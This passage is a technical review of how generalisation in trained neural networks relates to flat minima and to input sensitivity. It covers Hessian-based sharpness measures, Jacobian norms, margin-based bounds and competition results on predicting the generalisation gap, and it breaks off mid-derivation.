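# Generalisation, flat minima and robustness to input perturbations in trained neural networks

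## What do generalisation, flatness and input sensitivity mean, and how are they measured?

A neural network classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. The function is a sequence of layers containing many adjustable constants, called weights. Each layer multiplies the output of the previous one by a matrix of weights. Every layer but the last then applies a simple nonlinear function, called the activation function, to each entry. The last layer outputs the scores, which are called logits. A final step, softmax, exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. The resulting values are positive and add up to one, so they can serve as probabilities. The classifier predicts the class with the largest value.

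Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss on labelled examples. The loss is a number that grows as the network's outputs move away from the labels. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The loss is 0.105 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when it is 0.1. Theoretical work often uses squared loss, the squared distance between output and target. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers the average loss by repeatedly drawing a small random batch of examples, computing the gradient of their loss with respect to the weights, and moving the weights a small step in the opposite direction to the gradient.

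Training error is the share of training examples that the trained network gets wrong. Test error is the same share on examples kept out of training, and the generalisation gap is the difference in performance between the two sets. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) measures the gap in accuracy, while *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2020) measures it in loss. These measures can disagree. If a network misclassifies the same test images as before but puts more probability on the wrong class, its test loss rises but its test error doesn't change.

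Large networks often fit every training example, which is called interpolation. The gap between training and test accuracy then equals the test error, and the training data can no longer distinguish a good network from a poor one. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) point out in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* that the loss of a modern network has many minima with similar training loss but very different performance on new data. Researchers have proposed two properties that might distinguish these minima. One is flatness, which means that small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. The other is low input sensitivity, which means that small changes to the input barely change the output.

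Test accuracy tends to improve with small batches, correct labels, certain activation functions, and data augmentation (training on shifted or flipped copies of the images). The question is whether these choices, when they improve test accuracy, also flatten the minimum and lower input sensitivity. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. The answer also depends on the measures used, all of which have defects that can create a false link or hide a real one.

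### Input sensitivity

The network maps an input x to a vector of class probabilities p(x). The input Jacobian J(x) is the matrix whose entry Jᵢⱼ is the derivative of the i-th probability with respect to the j-th input coordinate. The Jacobian norm ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm of this matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Novak and colleagues average this norm over test inputs, which requires no labels.

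The norm has a concrete meaning in terms of noise. Add to x a small random vector Δ whose coordinates are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero and variance e. To first order the probabilities change by JΔ, and the squared length of that change is

Σᵢ (Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ Δⱼ)² = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ Jᵢⱼ Jᵢₖ Δⱼ Δₖ.

Now average over the noise. The product ΔⱼΔₖ averages to zero when j and k differ, and to e when they coincide, so only the squared entries of J remain:

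average of ‖p(x + Δ) − p(x)‖² ≈ e · ‖J‖².

If the Jacobian norm is 0.5 and the variance is 0.01, the squared change in the output vector averages 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, so the output typically changes by about 0.05.

This is average-case robustness, meaning tolerance of noise that isn't chosen to change the prediction. The term also covers common corruptions such as blur, but the formula does not, because blur is not Gaussian noise. Adversarial robustness concerns the worst perturbation up to a set size. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definitions. An adversarial example for x is the nearest input on which the predicted class differs, and a classifier is δ-robust at x if every input within distance δ of x gets the same prediction as x.

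A network can be much more sensitive to a perturbation in a particular direction than to random noise. A colour image of 24 by 24 pixels, the size in Novak and colleagues' largest experiment, has 1,728 coordinates. Noise of variance 0.01 per coordinate has a total length of about 4.2, and in the example above it moves the output by 0.05. If the Jacobian's whole norm of 0.5 lies in a single input direction, a perturbation of length 1 along that direction moves the output by about 0.5, ten times as much for about a quarter of the length. The noise has less effect because it is spread across all 1,728 dimensions, so only a small part of it usually lies along that direction.

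The Jacobian norm still bounds the worst case very close to x. With ten classes, the probabilities must sum to one, so J has at most nine independent directions, and the steepest slope at x lies between a third of the norm and the full norm. But an attacker can push the input to places where the function is steeper. The Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change over a whole region, would cover those places too.

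Measured sensitivity also depends on whether one differentiates the logits or the probabilities. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the probabilities is the Jacobian of the softmax times the Jacobian of the logits. With two classes, the slope of the probability p equals p(1−p) times the slope of the logit, so it can be small because the logit changes slowly or because p is close to 0 or 1. Novak and colleagues used probabilities because the logit version predicted test performance less well in their experiments. Other work uses logits, and the squared norm of the logit Jacobian, averaged over the training data, is called geometric complexity. Results for one version do not automatically apply to the other, since a network that grows more confident (puts more probability on its predicted class) can have a rising logit slope and a falling probability slope at once.

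The entries of J also depend on the units of the input. Scaling pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides every entry by 255 without changing what the classifier does. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raise this as a general objection to judging a network by its input gradients unless the input representation is fixed beforehand. Novak and colleagues rescaled all inputs to zero mean and unit variance, so their numbers can be compared between their own networks but not with numbers from a differently scaled dataset.

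### Sharpness

At a minimum of the training loss, the gradient with respect to the weights is zero, so the second derivatives determine how fast the loss rises nearby. The Hessian is the matrix of these second derivatives, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions in weight space. Sharpness usually means either the largest eigenvalue or the sum of the eigenvalues, which is the trace of the Hessian, and a minimum with low sharpness is called flat.

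Sensitivity to changes in the weights can also be measured on average, with the trace of the Hessian, or in the worst case, with its largest eigenvalue. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that Gaussian noise of variance ρ² on each weight raises the loss by about ρ²/2 times the trace, on average. The worst perturbation of length ρ raises it by about ρ²/2 times the largest eigenvalue.

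There are other definitions of flatness, and Josz (2025), in *On the geometry of flat minima*, finds no agreement among them. One early proposal uses the volume of the connected region around the minimum where the loss stays nearly constant. Dinh and colleagues proved that for networks with ReLU activations (max(z, 0), probably the most common choice) this volume is infinite at essentially every minimum, so it cannot be used to rank them. The Hessian can also be undefined, because ReLU has a kink at zero. Josz gives a three-weight example, (w₂·ReLU(w₁) + w₃ − 1)², with global minima at which the second derivatives do not exist.

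The usual argument that flat minima generalise treats the loss on new data as a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. If the training loss near its minimum is ½k·w², where k is the curvature, and the test loss is the same curve moved sideways by 0.1, then the test loss at the training minimum is 0.01 for k = 2 and 0.5 for k = 100. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, object that nothing justifies the sideways shift. If the test loss is instead the training loss plus some unrelated bump, the gap between the two at the minimum is the height of the bump there, which doesn't depend on curvature. The argument is a reason to hypothesise that flatter minima generalise better, but only experiments can show how often they do.

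The idea that flat minima generalise better motivated a successful training method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced. SAM minimises the highest training loss within a distance ρ of the current weights, rather than the loss at the weights themselves. Each update moves a distance ρ along the gradient, computes a new gradient there, and uses that second gradient to update the original weights.

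### Rescaling changes sharpness and leaves the function alone

The best-known objection to sharpness is that it can differ between networks that compute the same function. A network with two weights shows this. Let f(x) = b·a·x, with one training example x = 1, y = 1 and the loss ½(f(x) − y)². Every pair with ab = 1 fits the example perfectly. For these pairs, the second derivative of the loss is b² in the direction of a and a² in the direction of b, so the trace of the Hessian is a² + b². The trace is 2 for a = b = 1 and 100.01 for a = 10, b = 0.1. (It equals the largest eigenvalue, because the loss is constant along the curve ab = 1 and the other eigenvalue is therefore zero.) Both networks compute f(x) = x, so they have the same input slope of 1 and make the same prediction on every input.

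The extra curvature is a real property of the weights. Raising b by 0.1 makes the first network output 1.1, for a loss of 0.005, and the second output 2, for a loss of 0.5. But the extra curvature has no connection to what the function does with data.

Dinh and colleagues showed that this rescaling works in any ReLU network. Because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for positive α, multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves the network's function unchanged. Rescaling any minimum with a non-zero Hessian in this way can produce an equivalent minimum whose Hessian has an arbitrarily large trace and largest eigenvalue.

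In the two-weight network, a² + b² cannot fall below 2 while ab = 1, so rescaling can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp but not arbitrarily flat. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, therefore conclude that Dinh and colleagues refuted the claim that networks which generalise must be flat, but not the claim that flat networks generalise. Some architectures are an exception. Weight normalisation, for example, writes each weight vector as a length times a direction v/‖v‖, so the length of v is arbitrary, and rescaling v can increase or decrease the curvature with respect to v.

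SGD is unlikely to move from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) by itself, so such differences of scale are less of a concern when comparing two runs of the same algorithm. However, *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026), a study of the recent optimiser Muon, reports that they are frequent between models trained with different optimisers.

The natural repair is to count perturbations relative to the size of the weights they disturb. Relative flatness, from Petzka and colleagues, does this for one layer at a time. Let wₛ be the s-th row of the layer's weight matrix, and Hₛₜ the block of second derivatives with respect to rows s and t. The measure is

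κ = Σₛ Σₜ ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ · trace(Hₛₜ),

curvature multiplied by weight size. In the two-weight network it comes to a²·b² = 1 for either layer, whichever of the two settings one picks. The name is awkward, because a low value of relative flatness means a flat minimum; Walter and colleagues call a simplified version relative sharpness for that reason.

The Fisher-Rao norm takes another route to the same end. Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2017), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, define its square as the average of (θ·∇ℓ)², where θ is the vector of all weights and ∇ℓ the gradient of the loss on one example. In words, it is the squared rate at which the loss changes when every weight grows by the same proportion. For ReLU networks without bias terms they proved that this equals

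(L + 1)² · average of ⟨∂ℓ/∂f, f(x)⟩²,

where L is the number of hidden layers. Only the network's outputs appear on the right, so two networks that compute the same function must have the same norm.

Adaptive sharpness, which Andriushchenko and colleagues study in detail, scales the perturbation to each weight by that weight's magnitude. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) lists other measures based on information geometry.

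Invariance to rescaling does not guarantee that a measure predicts generalisation well. Petzka and colleagues compared several measures on 110 minima of LeNet5, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They varied the initialisation, learning rate, batch size and optimiser. Relative flatness correlated most strongly with the generalisation gap. The Fisher-Rao norm, which is also invariant, had the weakest correlation, weaker than that of the Hessian trace, which is not invariant. The test covered only one network and one dataset, and Petzka and colleagues had proposed relative flatness themselves.

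### Confidence flattens the loss

Cross-entropy causes another problem that none of these repairs removes. With two classes, its second derivative with respect to the logit is p(1−p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. This is 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so a more confident network looks flatter.

A classifier with a single weight makes the effect easy to follow. Let the logit be w·x and the probability of class one p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), and take one training example with x = 1 and label one. Any positive w gives the same prediction on every input, so test accuracy cannot depend on w. Everything else does:

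| Weight w (also the logit's slope in x) | p | Curvature p(1−p) | Relative flatness w²p(1−p) | Squared Fisher-Rao norm w²(1−p)² | Slope of p in x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.048 | 0.20 |
| 4.60 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.21 | 0.0021 | 0.045 |
| 6.91 | 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.048 | 0.00005 | 0.0069 |

Relative flatness falls more slowly than raw curvature because the growing weight partly offsets the drop, but it still falls once p exceeds about 0.92. The last column matters for the main question because the slope of the probability contains the same factor p(1−p) as the curvature. A training choice that only makes the network more confident will therefore lower both sharpness and the softmax Jacobian norm, so sharpness and the norm could be correlated without any deeper link between weights and inputs. The logit's slope rises as confidence grows.

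The same thing happens in full-sized networks. Walter and colleagues derived the curvature of cross-entropy with respect to the last layer's weights for a single example. Its trace is a confidence term, Σⱼ pⱼ(1−pⱼ) summed over the classes, times the squared length of the features entering that layer. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) tracks the confidence term through training in a convolutional network. The term starts near (C−1)/C for C classes, when the predictions are close to uniform, and shrinks as they sharpen. For ten classes, it falls from 0.9 to about 0.02 by the time the top class has probability 0.99.

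Qiao and Wang used this effect to construct a counterexample to the claim that flat minima generalise, which Dinh and colleagues had not refuted. They place n points evenly on an interval, assign them any labels, even random ones, and construct a two-layer ReLU network that outputs +γ or −γ at each point to match its label. The largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most of order (n²γ + 1)·e^(−γ), which goes to zero as γ grows, so a network can fit random labels perfectly and still be arbitrarily flat. By contrast, earlier work with noisy labels had found that every interpolating solution in this setting is sharp under squared loss. The construction does not show that SGD reaches such flat solutions, and Qiao and Wang also prove that flatness limits overfitting in regions where the network remains uncertain.

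Practical comparisons also show signs of the problem. Granziol (2020) argues in *Flatness is a False Friend* that weight decay, which penalises large weights, improves generalisation but should lead to sharper minima under cross-entropy, because smaller weights make the logits less extreme. In an experiment with the convolutional network VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, adaptive optimisers with weight averaging generalised better than SGD but reached minima 30 times sharper. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, used relative flatness and the Fisher-Rao norm and still found that weight decay, data augmentation and even SAM often led to both sharper minima and better test performance. They attribute this to more complex learned functions. Lower confidence on the training data could explain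 part of the extra sharpness, at least where the regulariser keeps the logits small.

Partial remedies exist. Andriushchenko and colleagues divide the logits by their standard deviation across classes before computing sharpness, so that scaling the last layer does not change the result. Chen and colleagues compute sharpness with squared loss even for networks trained on cross-entropy. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, replace the Hessian's trace with a soft version of its rank, roughly a count of the directions with appreciable curvature. They report reliable estimates of the generalisation gap for models that are not overly confident. This condition excludes many networks trained to interpolation with cross-entropy, because the loss keeps falling as the logits grow.

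## Do networks that are less sensitive near their data generalise better?

Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 image classifiers to test whether low input sensitivity is associated with a small generalisation gap. Their starting point was that larger networks often generalise better, even though classical complexity measures grow with the number of weights and so predict that larger networks will overfit. The best CIFAR-10 network in their experiments had roughly 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest one that could fit the training set.

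One way to resolve the puzzle is to measure a function's complexity only where the data lie. For example, x³·sin(x) looks more complicated than x, but between −0.01 and 0.01 it is nearly constant, while x rises linearly. Similarly, a large network could vary greatly over most of the input space but very little near realistic images.

Novak and colleagues measured sensitivity using the average Jacobian norm over test images, and they also counted linear regions. Each unit in a ReLU network is on or off, depending on the sign of its input, and as long as no unit switches, the logits are a linear function of the image. Moving the image along a path switches units on and off, and each switch is a transition into a new linear region, so the number of transitions roughly measures how much the function bends along the path. To stay near the data, they used loops made from horizontal shifts of a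 single test image (28 shifts for a handwritten digit), with about a million sample points on each loop.

### Near the data and away from it

The first experiment compared regions of input space for a single kind of network. Novak and colleagues trained a 20-layer ReLU network 128 times on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and averaged the results. They moved the input along three kinds of ellipse. The first kind had random axes and passed nowhere near a real digit. The second passed through three training images of different digits, and the points between them were blends, such as half a 3 and half a 7, that don't look like any digit. The third passed through three training images of the same digit, whose blends look more realistic.

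The Jacobian norm stayed about the same along the random ellipses. Along the ellipses through training images, it dropped sharply near each image and rose in between, more so between different digits than between copies of the same digit. Transitions followed the same pattern.

A network that fits its training data must be sensitive somewhere between the classes. Suppose two training images of different classes are a distance d apart, and the network gives each correct class a probability close to one. Along the straight line between the images, the output vector must move a distance of about √2, so its slope averages at least about √2/d. Training determines only where the network is sensitive, and in these networks that was mostly away from the training images.

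The softmax also lowers the Jacobian norm at confidently classified images, and would do so even if the logits changed at a constant rate. The transition count does not have this problem because it depends only on the hidden units.

### Comparing networks

To compare networks that generalise well with networks that don't, Novak and colleagues trained pairs of fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. The networks in each pair differed in only one setting: correct or random labels, augmented or unaugmented data, a ReLU or saturating activation function, or small batches or the full training set at every step. In all four comparisons, the setting that gave the smaller generalisation gap also gave the lower Jacobian norm. It also gave a lower transition count in every comparison except the one between small batches and the full training set.

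The comparison includes a pair of networks only if both classified every training image correctly, because a network could otherwise have a small gap by performing badly on both the training and test sets. Low sensitivity can be an advantage only in networks that already fit their data. For example, a classifier that returns the same probabilities for every image has a Jacobian norm of zero. With ten equally common classes, it gets 90% of the images wrong in both training and testing, so its gap is also zero.

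The augmentation pairs were an exception to this rule. Networks trained on shifted and flipped images rarely receive the originals, and few reached 100% accuracy on them. Novak and colleagues instead checked that every augmented network had higher test accuracy than its partner, so a smaller generalisation gap was not just the result of lower training accuracy.

They then trained networks with random combinations of width (1 to 65,536 units), depth (2 to 65 layers), five activation functions, five optimisers, learning rate, batch size and initial weight scale. On CIFAR-10, 2,160 networks fitted the whole training set, and those with a lower Jacobian norm tended to have a smaller generalisation gap. The same relationship appeared on every other dataset they tried. Training loss did not indicate which networks generalised best. The network that generalised best had a training loss many orders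 of magnitude higher than some that generalised worse.

The transition count failed in the sweep because larger networks have more units that can switch, so the count mostly reflected size. It is useful for comparing two networks of the same architecture, as in the pairs, but not networks of different sizes.

The sweep covers a wide range of networks, but all of them were fully connected, an architecture that practitioners had long abandoned for images in favour of convolutional networks. Small networks were more likely to be sampled, and the few that were 65,536 units wide had only two layers. The sweep also establishes only a correlation, since nobody set the Jacobian norm directly. Novak and colleagues warn against extending the result to tasks such as weather forecasting. A small change to a photograph rarely changes what it shows, so the correct function for images is itself insensitive.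 In other domains, a small change in the input may change the correct answer.

### Individual test images

A network's sensitivity at an image, measured by the Jacobian norm, only partly predicts whether the network will misclassify that image. Novak and colleagues found that the images with the very highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude lower than those of correctly classified ones.

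The softmax again explains this. If all the logits have roughly the same slope everywhere, the slope of the correct class's probability q is roughly proportional to q(1−q), as in the two-class case. An image with q = 0.999 has a loss of 0.001 and a factor q(1−q) of 0.001. At q = 0.5 the loss is 0.69 and the factor is 0.25. At q = 0.001 the network is badly wrong, with a loss of 6.9, but the factor is again 0.001. The full Jacobian behaves similarly, because the derivative of the softmax is close to zero whenever one class has nearly all the probability. The Jacobian norm can therefore be low even when the network is confident in the wrong class.

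This also raises a doubt about the sweep. The average norm over the test set partly measures how many images a network classifies with low confidence, and a network with low confidence on many test images will usually get many of them wrong. Some of the correlation between the norm and the generalisation gap may therefore come from confidence rather than from how fast the function changes. The weaker performance of the logit version of the norm, which lacks the softmax factor, supports this explanation. Evidence from logits, or from experiments that deliberately change sensitivity, would be more convincing.

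### Why low sensitivity could help on new data

*Robustness and Generalization* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) gives a theoretical reason to expect networks that are less sensitive near their data to generalise better. It starts from the idea that a new example close to a training example should have a similar loss. Xu and Mannor divide the space of possible examples, each an image with its label, into K cells chosen before training. They call a learning algorithm (K, ε)-robust if the loss on any new example differs by at most ε from the loss on every training example in the same cell.

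Suppose first that each cell's share of the training set equals the probability that a new example lands there. The loss on a new example differs by at most ε from the loss on any training example in the same cell, so the average loss on new data is within ε of the training loss.

In a finite sample, each cell's share of the training examples may differ slightly from its probability. If a cell has probability 3% but holds only 2% of the training examples, the unmatched 1% of new examples could have any loss up to the maximum, M. The total error from these mismatches is at most M times the sum of the absolute differences between share and probability over all cells, including those with no training examples.

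A standard inequality for such counts states that, with n training examples, the sum exceeds λ with probability at most 2ᴷ·e^(−nλ²/2). Setting this probability equal to δ and solving for λ gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ ε + M·√((2K·ln 2 + 2·ln(1/δ)) / n).

With 50,000 training images, a loss of one for each error, ε = 0, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 cells, the gap is at most 17 percentage points. Beyond about 36,000 cells, the bound exceeds 100 points and is useless.

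To apply this to a classifier, we need cells within which the loss doesn't change. The margin of a correctly classified training image is the distance to the nearest input that gets a different prediction. If every training image has a margin greater than γ, we can cover the input space with balls of radius γ/2. Any two points in a ball are at most γ apart, so a new image in the same ball as a training image gets the same prediction. If it also has the same label, it has the same loss. Hence ε = 0, and K is the number of balls times the number of classes. Wider margins allow larger balls, so fewer cells are needed and the bound is smaller.

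Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, supplied the step from the Jacobian to the margin. Let g be the difference between the probability of the correct class and that of the runner-up at a training image. For the prediction to change, the two probabilities have to meet, which requires the output vector to move at least g/√2. If the steepest slope of the network anywhere near the image is S, moving the input a distance r moves the output by at most r·S. The margin is therefore at least

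g / (√2·S).

For example, with g = 0.9 and S = 0.5, no perturbation shorter than 1.27 can change the prediction. Sokolić and colleagues prove a theorem of this form with a different constant. The relevant slope is the steepest one anywhere in the neighbourhood of the training image, out to the margin.

Unlike the classical bounds, this one does not include the number of weights or layers. This is relevant to the puzzle about size, because a huge network with gentle slopes near its training images gets the same guarantee as a small one with equally gentle slopes. Sokolić and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST with 5,000 training digits and weight normalisation, which fixes the length of each unit's weight vector. Deeper and wider networks had higher test accuracy, although bounds based on the size of the weight matrices predicted the reverse. The steepest slope at any training image fell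 as depth and width increased, which is consistent with the argument.

However, the steepest slope at any test image rose with depth. This does not necessarily contradict Novak and colleagues' finding that networks with a low norm on test images generalise better, because they averaged the norm over all the test images, whereas a maximum depends on a single image. A deeper network could have shallower slopes at most images and much steeper ones at a few.

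### The trouble with dimension

The weak point of the covering argument is that it produces too many cells. A useful bound required no more than about 36,000 cells. For a 24-by-24 colour image, even a very coarse division that cuts the range of each of the 1,728 coordinates in half produces 2¹⁷²⁸ cells, or about 10⁵²⁰.

Realistic images occupy only a tiny part of that space. If they lie on a k-dimensional surface within it, the number of balls of radius r needed to cover them grows as (1/r)^k, regardless of the number of pixels. Suppose that ten balls span the data along each dimension and that there are ten classes, so that K = 10^(k+1). The bound on the gap is then 53 percentage points for k = 3 and above 100 for k = 4. Photographs of animals and vehicles surely vary in more than four ways, given changes of pose, lighting, colour and background, so the bound is too loose to be informative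 even under this generous assumption about the data.

The bound still shows how sensitivity ought to affect generalisation. Halving the slope doubles the guaranteed margin and halves the number of balls along each dimension. In the three-dimensional example, this reduces the number of cells to 1,250 and the bound to 19 points. The effect grows with dimension, since the bound is proportional to γ^(−k/2).

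*Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) recounts that later refinements have improved the term containing K but left the role of ε unchanged. It also notes that a model can generalise well without coming from a robust algorithm. The theory therefore gives a reason why low sensitivity near the data would be enough for good generalisation, but doesn't show that it is necessary.

### Lowering sensitivity on purpose

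Sokolić and colleagues also reduced the Jacobian norm directly, which the sweep did not do, by adding its square at the training images to the loss. On CIFAR-10, with a network of nine convolutional layers, this penalty raised test accuracy from 60.9% to 66.2% with 2,500 training images, from 76.4% to 80.6% with 10,000, and from 87.4% to 89.0% with 50,000. On MNIST, test accuracy was higher with the penalty than with weight decay, by two percentage points with 1,000 training images (96.0% against 94.0%) and by a quarter of a point with 50,000.

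The gains shrink as the training set grows. This fits the covering argument, because a new image is more likely to have a close neighbour in a larger training set. But the Jacobian includes the softmax, so it can shrink just because the network becomes more confident.

In *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022) penalised geometric complexity, which is computed from the logits and rises with confidence, so a network cannot lower the penalty just by becoming more confident. The penalty again increased test accuracy, both for a fully connected network on MNIST and for ResNet-18, a convolutional network with connections that skip layers, on CIFAR-10. These experiments are better evidence than the sweep that sensitivity itself affects generalisation, although a penalty may also change other properties of the network.

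### Width and double descent

Dherin and colleagues also measured how geometric complexity changes with network size. As a network gets wider, its test loss often rises to a peak and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. When they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a range of widths, geometric complexity rose and fell alongside the test loss, so past the peak, wider networks were less sensitive at the training images.

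Test loss plotted against geometric complexity followed a noisy U-shape, lowest at intermediate complexity and higher on both sides. This should be expected when the comparison includes networks that are too simple for the task. A constant classifier, for example, has zero geometric complexity and poor test loss.

This result removes two of the doubts about the original sweep. It concerns logits, so softmax saturation cannot produce it, and it uses only training images. But it covers one architecture and one dataset, and it does not explain why wide networks end up less sensitive. Novak and colleagues had conjectured, without testing it, that a large network can fit the data in many more ways, including many insensitive ones, while a small network has little freedom and ends up with extreme weights.

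### A competition to predict generalisation

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes the most independent test, a public contest at the NeurIPS machine learning conference. Entrants wrote programs that took a trained network and its training data, but no test images, and returned a number meant to be higher for networks with a larger generalisation gap. The organisers ran the programs on 550 convolutional image classifiers in eight collections, trained until they fitted their training data almost perfectly. Two networks with the same architecture and perfect training accuracy could differ by up to 20 percentage points in test accuracy, depending on the optimiser, learning rate or batch size.

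For each pair of networks, the organisers recorded which had the larger predicted gap and which had the larger real gap. They then measured how much information the predicted ordering gives about the real one among networks that share particular hyperparameters, such as depth or learning rate. A program that only detects depth therefore scores low. A score of 0 means no information, and 100 would be a perfect ordering.

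The top two entries both measured how a network responds to altered training images. In *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, the winners, Natekar and Sharma (2020), blended two training images of the same class in equal parts and measured how often the network misclassified the blend. They multiplied this error rate by an index of how tightly the network's internal representations of each class cluster.

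They chose blends over noise or recolouring because an arbitrary alteration can make an image unlike anything in the training data. Every network performs badly on such images, so comparing the networks on them is worthless. A blend moves the image towards another real one. On a collection of networks trained on photographs of house numbers, the blends alone scored 22.8. Their simpler baseline, the loss on training images after ordinary changes of colour, contrast and framing, scored 6.6.

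The runner-up, *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric* (Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam, 2021), did use ordinary alterations. It flipped, cropped and recoloured training images or reduced them to outlines, and penalised a network whenever its prediction changed. The penalty was heavier for failing after a flip than for failing on an outline drawing, because flipping an image doesn't change its texture. The best version scored 41.8 on the public leaderboard but 10.6 on the private one that decided the ranking. The penalties had been chosen by trial and error, and values that work for some networks evidently may not work for others.

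### Perturbation response curves

Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, extended the blending idea on the same 550 networks. Natekar and Sharma had measured accuracy only on equal blends of two images. Schiff and colleagues varied the second image's share from zero to a half and plotted accuracy against that share. They found pairs of networks with the same accuracy on equal blends in which the network whose accuracy fell much earlier also had the larger generalisation gap. Their Gi-score, modelled on the Gini coefficient of income inequality, measures how far the curve is from that of an ideal network whose accuracy never drops.

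The table gives each collection's scores for blends within a class. VGG and Network-in-Network are older convolutional designs, and CINIC-10 is a larger dataset related to CIFAR-10.

| Images and type of network | Error on equal blends alone | Gi-score (Schiff and colleagues) | Winning entry (Natekar and Sharma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG type | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, Network-in-Network | 14.18 | 30.54 | 25.86 |
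| House numbers, Network-in-Network | 22.75 | 41.75 | 32.05 |
| CINIC-10, convolutional with batch normalisation | 30.30 | 22.97 | 31.79 |
| CINIC-10, convolutional without it | 19.51 | 11.46 | 15.92 |
| Flowers, Network-in-Network | 35.30 | 42.44 | 43.99 |
| Pets, Network-in-Network | 9.99 | 16.21 | 12.59 |
| Clothing, VGG type | 7.75 | 5.10 | 9.24 |
| Average | 17.48 | 21.41 | 21.43 |

The Gi-score measures only the response to perturbed inputs and uses no information about clusters, yet its average equals the winning entry's. Combining it with the accuracy on equal blends raised the average to 23.62. However, Schiff and colleagues tried many scores and combinations after the competition, so the best of them will look somewhat better on these known data than it would on new networks.

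The variation between rows matters more than the averages. All three measures carry a good deal of information about the networks trained on flowers but almost none about the VGG-type networks trained on CIFAR-10, even though the Jacobian norm had done well on that dataset for fully connected networks. Blending images of different classes after the first layer worked better for the VGG-type networks, but still scored only 7.88. Schiff and colleagues have no theory of which perturbation suits which architecture.

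Blending images predicted the generalisation gap better than adding Gaussian noise did. The Jacobian norm measures the response to this kind of noise, and most of the directions the noise covers are unrelated to how real images differ. Blending moves an image only towards other real images. The comparison therefore suggests that sensitivity along the directions in which the data vary is more informative than sensitivity averaged over every direction, and that the Jacobian norm, though useful, includes a lot of sensitivity that doesn't matter for new images.

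## How could flatness in the weights limit sensitivity to the inputs?

If low input sensitivity helps a network on new data, flat minima could help by keeping sensitivity low. Flatness concerns changes to the weights rather than the input, so it isn't obvious why it would limit sensitivity. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, found a connection in the first layer, where the network multiplies the input directly by a matrix of weights.

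Call that matrix W₁. The input x affects the network only through the product W₁x. Replacing x with x + Δ changes the product by W₁Δ. But one can get exactly the same change by leaving x alone and adding the matrix

V = W₁Δxᵀ / ‖x‖²

to W₁, because Vx = W₁Δ. The later layers receive the same numbers either way, so the outputs are identical. The size of V is at most ‖W₁‖·‖Δ‖/‖x‖, where ‖W₁‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. If the image has length 10, the spectral norm is 2 and the input change has length 1, then V has length at most 0.2. At a flat minimum, small weight changes barely affect the outputs on the training examples, so small changes to the training inputs should barely affect them either.

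### The inequality

Ma and Ying turn this into a bound for a network with a single output f. Let z = W₁x, and let g be the gradient of f with respect to z.

The weight in row j and column k of W₁ multiplies xₖ and adds the result to zⱼ, so the derivative of f with respect to that weight is gⱼxₖ. Squaring these derivatives and adding them up gives

‖∇_W₁ f‖² = Σⱼ Σₖ gⱼ²xₖ² = ‖g‖²·‖x‖².

The derivative of f with respect to the input is the vector W₁ᵀg, whose length is at most ‖W₁‖·‖g‖. Combining the two results to eliminate g,

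‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖² / ‖x‖²) · ‖∇_W₁ f‖².

This holds at any setting of the weights. Flatness comes in through the squared loss, (1/2n)·Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² for n training examples. The second derivative of this loss with respect to a single weight θ is

(1/n) · Σᵢ [(∂f/∂θ)² + (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)·∂²f/∂θ²].

At interpolation every f(xᵢ) − yᵢ is zero, so only the squared first derivatives remain. Summing over all the weights gives the trace of the Hessian H, which therefore equals the average of ‖∇_θ f(xᵢ)‖², the squared gradient of the output with respect to all the weights. The first-layer weights are only some of these, so their gradient can't be longer than the full one. Averaging over the training set and replacing each ‖xᵢ‖ with the smallest gives the final inequality:

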